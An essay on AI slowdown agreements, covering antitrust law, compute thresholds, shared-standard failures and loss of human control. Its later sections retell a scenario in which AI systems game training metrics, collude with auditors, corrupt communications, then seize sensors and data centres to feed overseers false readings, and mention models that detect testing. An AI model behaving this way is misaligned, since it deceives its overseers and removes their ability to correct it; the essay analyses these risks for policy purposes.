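Researchers saw the conflict between competition law and AI safety years before the companies called for a slowdown. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined it in 2021. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume once the first developer has dealt with the danger and its model meets agreed safety thresholds.

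American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. As Felstead explains, a pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. The legal risk is small for a company that pauses by itself, large for companies that sign a formal pact, and somewhere in between for companies that each sign a separate contract with the same auditor.

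A court may reject safety as a defence even if it agrees to weigh it. In a case Felstead cites, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of competition law. Written commitments, inspections and penalties make companies less likely to cheat on a pause, but they also help prove that the companies made an illegal agreement. A company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused.

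American authorities have shown little enthusiasm for a broad antitrust exemption. In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance on collaboration between competitors. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to break the law on sharing information and collaborating (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In September, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", a business term for keeping competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

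Some legislators are more sympathetic. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, would let companies agree to delay or limit AI to reduce listed security risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The companies would first have to tell the Justice Department about the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for security. A House version introduced the same day had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

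The burden of proof protects outsiders, but the bill does less for them on entry and appeal. The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so outsiders would struggle to challenge an agreement they couldn't read. The bill sets no time limit on agreements and gives newcomers no right to join them. It expressly forbids price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts when companies share information, but does not repeat the ban for agreements to delay. A court would probably find that price-fixing had a purpose other than security, but it would be harder to judge an agreement that is honestly meant to improve security and still entrenches its members.

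An earlier proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dealt with that case more directly. Bob Latta offered it in June, and under it companies would have lost the exemption if the attorney general or the FTC found that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the Senate bill, by contrast, the government can defeat an agreement that meets the purpose test only by showing that the agreement is likely to increase security risks overall.

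An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin points out, and its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

Companies could avoid the problem by asking for a law that binds them all. Felstead thinks this would be the cleanest solution, since obeying a legal duty to stop is not a conspiracy. In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he was outlining legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Legislation is public and legislators can amend it, which gives outsiders more protection than a private pact. But American courts generally don't punish companies for lobbying,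 even for a law that hurts their rivals. Established companies could therefore use legislation to create a barrier to entry that they could not lawfully create by private agreement.

### Does fear of the law block useful work?

Supporters of an antitrust exemption worry more that companies will cooperate too little. Cautious companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they think the authorities might object, which Lawfare calls dangerous in an industry where competition already encourages cutting corners. The International Center for Law & Economics gives an example from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on sale. Just Security adds that American companies are not working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models' abilities.

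It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the law. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep rivals away from unreleased models, and an antitrust exemption would not remove those reasons. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting.

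But the fear can do harm even if it is unfounded, and clearer guidance would have few downsides. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the FTC and the Justice Department to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Sharing test results or warnings about an attack helps outsiders and is of little use to a cartel, so the authorities could protect such exchanges without approving joint limits on output. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", but even someone who agrees with them could support this narrower protection.

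### The Berlin Conference

States can form cartels too, and no competition authority can fine them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, met to settle disputes over trade and territory in Africa. No African government took part. The conference's General Act opened the Congo basin to merchants from every country and required any power that took new land on the African coast to notify the others and establish real authority there. The American delegate, John Kasson, suggested requiring the consent of the people who lived on the land, but the conference did not adopt the idea.

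The European powers got much of what they wanted from one another. By 1914 they controlled about nine tenths of Africa without fighting each other over how to divide it, although Britain and France came close in 1898.

The signatories also promised to look after the well-being of Africans, but that promise had much less force. In the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, officials forced people to collect rubber, and many historians estimate that millions died under his rule. Leopold kept the colony until 1908, when Belgium took it over after a long public campaign abroad. A power that broke the rules on claims risked retaliation from its rivals, but Africans had no seat at the conference, and no court would hear their complaints.

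The United States and China could make a similar bargain over AI. They might agree to leave each other's projects alone, prevent everyone else from building advanced systems, and sell access on their own terms. They might sincerely promise to share the benefits, but other countries would have no way to hold them to it.

The analogy to the Berlin Conference fails in important ways. The powers at Berlin were claiming other people's land, whereas an agreement to hold back dangerous AI requires its members to give something up and may protect everyone. The conference also probably didn't cause the conquest of Africa, since the scramble for territory had already begun and pairs of powers settled most of the borders in later deals. Without the conference, Africans might have suffered the same conquest along with wars between the European powers.

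The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer match for an agreement that limits who may build a dangerous technology. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the rest forgo them. The other members chose to sign, were promised help with civilian nuclear power, and can withdraw.

The colonial comparison may be too reassuring in one respect, though. Colonial governments depended on African soldiers, clerks and workers, whose strikes and protests helped end European rule in most of the continent within about 80 years of the conference. States with AI systems that could do those jobs would depend much less on the people they excluded.

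## How can shared standards miss the main danger?

Members of an agreement may avoid all the faults of a cartel by binding themselves first, admitting anyone who qualifies and publishing everything, yet still share a standard that measures something other than the danger. In the fictional treaty between the United States and China, both countries ran the agreed tests honestly, but the tests had a gap. Ordinary pressures tend to produce such gaps even when all the negotiators are competent and sincere.

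### What negotiators can count

Regulators would like to single out the AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, but nobody can measure that risk directly. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a useful threshold has to be a compromise between the property that deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure in practice.

Most shared standards use training compute as their measure of risk. A developer can calculate it before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time, so a regulator can step in early. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute an objective and pragmatic, though indirect, proxy for risk. Compute limits also leave most of the industry alone because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, only a few companies can carry out the largest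 training runs, and only once or twice a year.

The limits in current rules cluster around 10²⁶ FLOP, while proposals for international agreements vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight such proposals and found that four gave a specific figure.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes a "systemic risk" and adds duties |
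| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 10²⁶ | Developers had to report to the government |
| Treaty proposals: licensing or monitoring | 10²² to 10²⁵ | Developers need permission or must accept monitoring |
| Treaty proposals: prohibition | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ | Nobody may train the model |

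The need to count things also affects which harms a law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all current American state bills define catastrophe by deaths and economic damage, with thresholds of 50–100 deaths and $1 billion. A small group could use AI to take lasting control of a country without reaching either figure. The European Union's broader definition includes violations of rights, which are harder to count.

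### What the least willing party accepts

When every party has to agree, the party that wants the weakest standard determines how strict it is. Suppose each country's preferred strictness is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The least willing of five countries would want about 17 on average, and the least willing of twenty about 5. A majority vote would produce something near 50 in both cases. Adding members therefore weakens a consensus standard, even if the newcomers are no more reluctant than the founders.

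Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, sees this danger in the United Nations' consensus process, where negotiators may weaken a text so that everyone will agree to it. The signatories of the Paris Call, for example, support outside evaluation only where they consider it appropriate.

Lawmakers do not need unanimity, but they face similar pressure from the companies they regulate. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation of the most advanced models, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to a bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement. CSIS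 concludes that the strictest proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law.

Shared standards often lose the provisions that are hardest to follow, including some that bear directly on losing control of a system. But a modest standard can be strengthened later. Illinois copied most of the Californian and New York model and added mandatory independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Illinois could add them because it did not need the other states' consent.

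### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. At this rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years (10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴), or about an eightieth as much. A developer could then reach it while staying well below the compute limit, without breaking any rule.

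The threefold rate is probably too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Other estimates mostly fall within this range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling every 4.5 months, which is also about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate.

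| Improvement per year | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) | Compute needed after four years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²² |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10²⁵ | 10²² |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The best guess for the figure after four years is 10²² FLOP. Sixteen chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second could reach that in about a week. The halt treaty drafted by MIRI's team, the strictest of the proposals, would begin to monitor training only at that level.

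The bottom row is hard to believe, since a single such chip could do 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in under five hours. The fastest rates almost certainly can't continue for four years. Even the middle rows are uncertain, because companies often keep their training compute secret and may tune models to do well on the benchmarks researchers use to compare them.

Small training runs may also benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the efficiency improvement could be only 20-fold for runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold in ten years. If most of the gains go to very large runs, a developer far below the limit will not catch up as quickly as the table implies.

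Small developers can train a model to imitate a larger one that someone else has already trained, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives an early example in which a small language model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train. A compute limit applied to each training run separately would miss most of the compute that went into such a model.

Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it make many attempts at a problem or reason for longer. This uses more inference compute, the processing power that runs a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can do much more work on each answer. Neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's order covers inference compute.

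Regulators could monitor inference too. Ansari examined twenty ways to do so. Fifteen already rely on technology in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a highly capable state that wanted to evade monitoring, which is a serious weakness for a treaty between the United States and China.

### One number for two purposes

Regulators can revise a compute limit, but they first have to decide whether to raise or lower it. A limit meant to pick out the leading models must rise as those models grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, which would take a limit of 10²⁶ to about 6 × 10²⁸ after four years. If the limit is meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, it must fall as training becomes more efficient, to 10²² at Epoch AI's best guess. The two figures differ by a factor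 of about six million.

Political pressure has mostly been to raise the thresholds. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). In October 2026, David Sacks complained that a draft American bill with a limit of 10²⁵ would eventually cover small start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both objections are reasonable if the purpose is to regulate the biggest companies.

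*The Closing Window* (2026) says a limit can prevent disaster only if dangerous models require large clusters of chips that inspectors can watch, and any model small enough to escape the limit is harmless. Developers might undermine the first condition by spreading one training run across many small clusters. Governments could respond by restricting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a competent developer might hide that traffic.

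Replacing compute with a relative measure solves only part of the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would define advanced AI as anything no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad set of tests. This definition never goes out of date, but as better models appear, older ones stop meeting it, even if they can still help a novice make a dangerous virus.

### The case for a rough filter

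In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a standard defence of compute limits, Heim and Koessler treat the limit as an initial filter. A model that crosses it gets closer scrutiny, and other evidence decides what happens next. Supporters of compute limits have never claimed that 10²⁶ FLOP separates safe systems from dangerous ones. The EU can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and the band that GCSP describes would come with periodic reviews as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* accepts that new techniques would soon make any fixed limit obsolete, and proposes that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, guided by capability tests.

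Regulators can get some warning even from a limit that nobody revises, because new abilities usually appear first in the largest models. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the limit. Regulators would examine that model. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, they would then have a year before the ability became available below the limit. They would have about two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and about seven months if it improved sixtyfold. That time could be valuable if they used it to prepare defences or lower the limit.

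This defence is convincing for national laws, which a government can change by itself. It is weaker for a treaty, where any party that benefits from the old limit can refuse to change it. Even a regulator with the power to act alone may hesitate. The European Commission can revise its threshold without a new law, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold dated from 2023, and observers expected tens of models to pass it within months.

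When a filter wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on tests and everyone can see the mistake. But a dangerous model that stays below the filter's threshold gets no further tests, and perhaps nobody finds out that it is dangerous. Regulators could reduce this problem by testing a random sample of smaller models each year.

Another option is to rely less on technical limits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A duty to publish a safety plan will not become obsolete the way a numerical limit does. But the duty applies only to the companies a law covers, and American states still use compute to decide which companies to cover.

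### Tests and real use

A model that crosses the limit is tested, but the tests have problems too. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of that meeting, describes persistent gaps between what tests measure and how AI systems behave in real use. These gaps exist partly because users give models tools, memory and long tasks that the testers did not include, and partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

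Even a test that perfectly resembles real use can miss rare failures, which add up when a model is used at scale. If a model completes 10,000 independent trials without a dangerous failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handles a billion requests a day could fail 300,000 times daily. For most products this would be a nuisance, but if a system had access to weapons or power grids, a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

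A common standard can make it harder to close the gap between what a test measures and what the testers care about. Developers have strong reasons to train models to pass any test required for sale, so scores may improve without any change in the behaviour the testers cared about. Keeping some tests secret and replacing them often would help. But governments that negotiated for years over a test may resist changing it, and companies want to know in advance what they must pass.

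### After the certificate

Passing a test is evidence of safety, but people can easily give it too much weight. Suppose 10% of new systems are dangerous, and the agreed test catches half of these and passes every safe system. Out of 100 systems, 95 pass, and 5 of those are dangerous. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. But if companies and governments respond by giving the system ten times as much important work, the expected harm rises about fivefold.

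Regulators have limited attention, so they also use certificates to decide where they can stop looking. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's new enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small will have to accept much of what companies report. Compute rules already depend on developers' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical means of checking those figures in the jurisdictions it examined.

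Iraq's nuclear programme shows how a clean inspection report can mislead. Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1972. Through the 1980s, inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, in the places Iraq had listed, and found none missing. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some worked at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that the inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings where Iraq had declared no nuclear material.

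The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. This was partly a failure of compliance, because Iraq had broken its duty to declare the work. But even inspectors who followed their normal procedures perfectly had almost no chance of discovering the breach. The IAEA had the power to ask to inspect other places, but it had never used it at an undeclared site.

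In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a remedy, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must report much more of their nuclear activity. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, sometimes within 24 hours, and take samples that may reveal secret work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

The IAEA improved its standard, but it approved the change only six years after the discovery. Epoch AI's best guess is that AI training would become a million times more efficient in that time. The world also survived the failure that showed inspectors the gap, but people might not survive a similar failure involving a misaligned superintelligence.

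### One test for everyone

When all developers follow one standard, any flaw in it is a shared failure, a fault that affects many systems at once because they rely on the same design, test or assumption. For example, if the shared test checks for dangerous behaviour only in English, every developer could miss the same behaviour in Mandarin.

A shared test can make disaster more or less likely, depending on whether one safe system can stop an unsafe one. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw in their system. If they use independent tests, the chance that at least one of them misses a flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they all use the same test, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 20%. The shared test is therefore much safer when a single unsafe system is enough to cause disaster.

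Now suppose that one safe system could contain all the unsafe ones, perhaps by detecting their attacks and repairing the damage. Disaster then happens only if all five developers miss the flaw. With independent methods, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, but with one shared method it is still 20%. Sharing a standard therefore greatly increases the risk here, though it reduced the risk in the first case.

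| Method | Disaster if one unsafe system is enough | Disaster if one sound system can contain the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent methods | 67% | 0.03% |
| One shared method | 20% | 20% |
| Five methods with a 5% chance of a common blind spot | 60% | 5% |
| One shared method plus five independent extra tests | 19% | 0.6% |

Nobody knows which of these worlds we live in. Given the figures in the first two rows, the shared method is the better choice unless we are at least 70% confident that one sound system could contain the others. That is a lot of confidence to have when a defender has to protect everything and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

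AI developers also rarely use truly independent methods, because they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and train similar designs on much of the same data. In the third row, each developer's total chance of missing the flaw is still 20%, but we assume a 5% chance that they all share a blind spot. The chance that all five miss the flaw rises from 0.03% to 5%, so competition protects people much less than the first row suggests.

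The last row shows how to get most of both benefits. Every developer passes the common test, then adds one of its own that has an independent 50% chance of catching a flaw the common test missed. This is slightly safer than the shared method alone in the first world and about thirty times safer in the second. An agreement could therefore set a minimum and require each developer, or each country, to choose further tests without copying the others. This approach would cost more, and companies might object to doing more than the common certificate requires.

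### The Basel rules

Banking is a large example of shared failure. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators from leading economies, agreed on how much capital an international bank should hold. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. The basic requirement was 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary business loan counted in full, so a $100 loan needed $8 of capital. A $100 home mortgage counted at half its value, so it needed $4.

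American rules adopted in 2001 and the second Basel accord of 2004 gave a risk weight of only 20% to many securities with top credit ratings, including bundles of mortgages, so a bank needed only $1.60 of capital to hold $100 of them. A bank could sell its mortgages, buy top-rated securities backed by similar mortgages, and reduce its required capital by 60%, although the borrowers were no more likely to repay. Banks in many countries bought such securities, so they were exposed to the same error. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's, one of the main rating agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

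In June 2007 the regulator of Northern Rock, a British bank, approved the bank's own risk models under the new Basel rules. The approval allowed the bank to hold less capital, and in July it announced a 30% increase in its dividend. By mid-September its depositors were queuing to withdraw their money. The rules measured whether Northern Rock could absorb losses on its loans, but its immediate problem was that the markets it borrowed from had stopped lending.

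The Basel rules were only one cause of the 2008 crisis. Reckless lending, careless ratings and heavy borrowing by firms outside the rules also contributed. The 1988 accord had probably made many banks stronger, and regulators later raised capital requirements and added rules about access to cash. But the accord's low risk weights had overlooked a risk and also rewarded banks for taking it. A treaty that treated every model below 10²⁶ FLOP as low risk could similarly encourage developers to build many powerful systems just below that threshold.

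### What the current documents cover

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing the main danger than the American state laws do. It is a voluntary guide to meeting binding duties in the AI Act, and Chatham House considers it contested and open to political pressure. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

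Commitment 8 of the code may also help with complacency after a certificate. It requires each company to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. The company must give these people enough money, staff, information and compute, and must promote a healthy risk culture, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. Someone therefore remains responsible for a danger after the tests are over. But each company assigns responsibility only within itself, so the commitment does not put anyone in charge of a flaw that several companies share.

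The Commission's list of risks has no separate entry for lasting rule by a few people, although its entries on manipulation and threats to rights overlap with it. Companies also have considerable influence over how the rules work. Ansari cites a criticism that by relying on "systemic risk", the AI Act leaves private firms to define much of what that term means.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and 29 governments backed, summarises the evidence for policymakers and does not set rules, so it can describe dangers that negotiators would find awkward to regulate. But a broad scientific summary can lag behind the technology. Its estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves twofold to sixfold a year comes from a 2024 study, and even the top of that range is below Epoch AI's best guess. If the true rate were tenfold, negotiators who used the sixfold figure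 to plan a limit four years ahead would overestimate the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about eight.

The Singapore Consensus deals most directly with the weaknesses of testing. Casper and Mindermann call for tests that still work when a model recognises them, and for ways to confirm that companies can trust the AI systems they use to supervise other AI. They also want agreed risk thresholds, secure access for outside evaluators, and ways for authorities to learn about powerful systems that companies use only internally. These measures would address several of the gaps in compute limits.

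However, the consensus covers technical research and explicitly excludes AI policy. It can identify a test that governments need, but it cannot settle who must run the test or what should happen when a model fails it. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use those methods.

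## Could people lose control while every agreement is kept?

Stronger incentives to use existing safety methods would prevent many accidents, but a society could have those incentives and still lose control. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such a society in "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (2021). Its people take the dangers of AI seriously, fix problems as they find them and sign treaties that seem to work. They still end up dead or powerless, even though nobody tries to become a dictator and the AI systems have no hidden goals unrelated to their training.

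### Christiano's story

In the story, AI runs factories, shipping and construction, chooses investments and designs military drones. At first people can follow what it is doing. But engineers gradually lose the ability to judge a factory design by studying it, so developers can't train systems on people's opinions of the designs. They instead train the systems on measurable results, such as whether a factory's products sell, whether an adviser makes the client's balance grow, and whether drones keep cities safe in war games.

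Systems find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, and developers respond with better measures.

| What goes wrong | How developers fix it |
|---|---|
| An adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, so the balance grows until the client tries to withdraw it | They penalise the system if anyone later discovers fraud |
| A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist | They use the corrected accounts and add a large penalty |
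| Drones let the enemy take a city in a war game, but corrupt its communications so that all seems well | They check satellites and other evidence |

These repairs work, in that systems learn to avoid anything an investigation would eventually uncover. This is almost as good as behaving well as long as investigators can uncover every serious problem, but training never penalises a harm that nobody discovers.

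As AI takes over more of the economy, it also builds the sensors and checks the auditors' work. People who take apart a suspicious factory find machinery whose purpose they can't work out. Watchdog systems still raise alarms, but people can't tell which are real, so they stop reacting. They know the treaties roughly work because nobody is dying, but they no longer understand what the treaties do.

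Eventually the systems seize the sensors and data centres and stop anyone who tries to interfere. They permanently replace the incoming data with favourable readings, so the results look perfect on every measure their developers used.

People could have shut everything down earlier, while they still understood enough to do it. They carried on because any country that stopped alone would have become militarily irrelevant. A joint halt would have removed that obstacle, so the story is partly an argument for a broader agreement than the ones its characters signed. Those agreements banned only some of the worst abuses.

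One reader asked why no inspection system would earn a reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that the plan might depend on steps that people couldn't recognise as harmful even after someone had pointed out the dangers. He admitted this was one of the more pessimistic parts of the story. He had made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each count. He also thought the story would be much less frightening if the change took 30 years instead of three, because people would have more time to find a solution.

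### When nobody needs people

Christiano's story still depends on AI systems that pursue the wrong thing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control through a series of small changes, without a sudden takeover. They distinguish explicit means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, from a less visible protection, which is that economies, states and cultures have needed people to function and so have had to serve them reasonably well.

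Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A culture that led its members to stop working or having children would lose ground to others. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and produce most of the culture, all these pressures weaken.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years mainly because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. This probably understates what reformers achieved by argument and protest, but even their campaigns often relied on the threat of a strike.

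Losses in one area can cause losses in another, even if nobody intends the overall result. People without wages have less money to support political campaigns, and politicians who depend less on them may write laws that favour further automation. AI systems that produce most news and entertainment could make the change seem natural.

People lose control by handing decisions to AI only if they can't take those decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently losing any realistic means of restoring it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people and that refusing to use it could be a grave mistake.

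### Competition below the level of treaties

A treaty between the United States and China could limit training runs and military AI without affecting how a bank in Ohio competes with a bank in Texas. Duvenaud expects companies to drop human workers even if everyone involved would prefer to keep them. Once AI surgeons are clearly better, for example, a hospital that let a person operate would seem irresponsible.

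How far this process goes depends on how much human control costs. Suppose two groups of companies start with equal sales. One keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows 10% a year, while the other hands those decisions to AI and grows 15% a year. The first group's share of sales falls to 29% after 20 years and 10% after 50, although its sales are still rising. If the second group grows only 10.5% a year, the first still has 44% after 50 years. Most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on human control being expensive, and nobody knows whether it will be.

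Departments within one government also compete for budgets, and officials compete for promotion, whether or not their country is racing China. An official who checks every AI recommendation may process a tenth as many cases as one who accepts them all.

A slowdown could reduce these pressures by giving people time to adapt, but it wouldn't remove them, because companies could keep installing the AI they already had. In Plan A, the treaty is still holding when only 8% of Americans have jobs and the rest depend on a dividend. Their government could afford to pay the dividend but might no longer need to.

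Peace might have mixed effects. Duvenaud thinks governments that let people participate in important decisions would be at a disadvantage against those that didn't, and a durable peace would make that disadvantage less dangerous. But rivalry has given governments a reason to educate citizens and grant them rights, because doing so produced stronger armies and economies. AI would weaken that reason whether or not countries were at peace.

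Even a united world would have to restrain internal competition. In his summary of the interview, Rob Wiblin compares this to the resources a human body uses to fight cancer. A world government would need to police companies, agencies and AI systems for as long as they could grow faster by ignoring human interests.

### Barak's "hot mess"

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak describes the bad outcome he considers most likely as a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single event or cause explains the result. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the parties intended to become a four-year global conflict.

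The contributing problems could each fall well short of catastrophe. Job losses and inequality might damage trust, minor safety incidents might frighten people, and governments might swing between rapid deployment and panicked restrictions. A country could then ban self-driving cars while deploying autonomous weapons.

Barak's sample scenario ends in a secret arms race between the United States and China, with one side tempted to strike first, so it isn't an example of a kept agreement. He also lists poor international cooperation among the causes. But most of the other causes he lists could occur under a treaty, and a slowdown might even add to them if voters blamed it for lost jobs or delayed medicines.

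Barak's ranking is weaker evidence than it may appear. The category he defines as both "none of the above" and "all of the above" covers many futures, so it could well be the likeliest even if no particular version were likely. Many messes would also end without lock-in. He thinks the years after 2030 will more likely than not be very good for humanity.

### What an agreement would have to cover

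Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening human control, and they think this will require international coordination. A country that acted alone might lose business to others. An agreement that dealt with these risks would need to go well beyond chips and safety tests:

- **Decisions.** People would keep authority over certain choices and have enough time and information to refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends explicit protection for human authority in armed forces, and suggests that preserving it even in hostile countries may make everyone safer.
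- **Competition.** All companies in a market would bear similar costs for human oversight, so none could gain by dropping it.
- **Income.** Governments would tax the profits from AI and coordinate their rates, so that owners couldn't avoid the tax by moving abroad.
- **Political rights.** Citizens would keep their votes, their right to protest and their access to AI that works for them, whether or not the state needed their labour.

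Inspectors would struggle to verify much of this. They can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't easily tell whether an official is really making decisions. A minister who signs 200 AI-drafted orders in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each, on average, and may not understand any of them.

Governments would also have less reason to enforce the rules on one another. A forbidden weapon built by China would endanger the United States, but if China let AI run its pension system, most of the harm would fall on Chinese citizens. In this respect the agreement would resemble a human rights treaty more than an arms control treaty, and states often tolerate human rights abuses by their partners. Each country's citizens and courts would therefore have to do much of the enforcement while they still had the power.

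### Could voters and governments step in?

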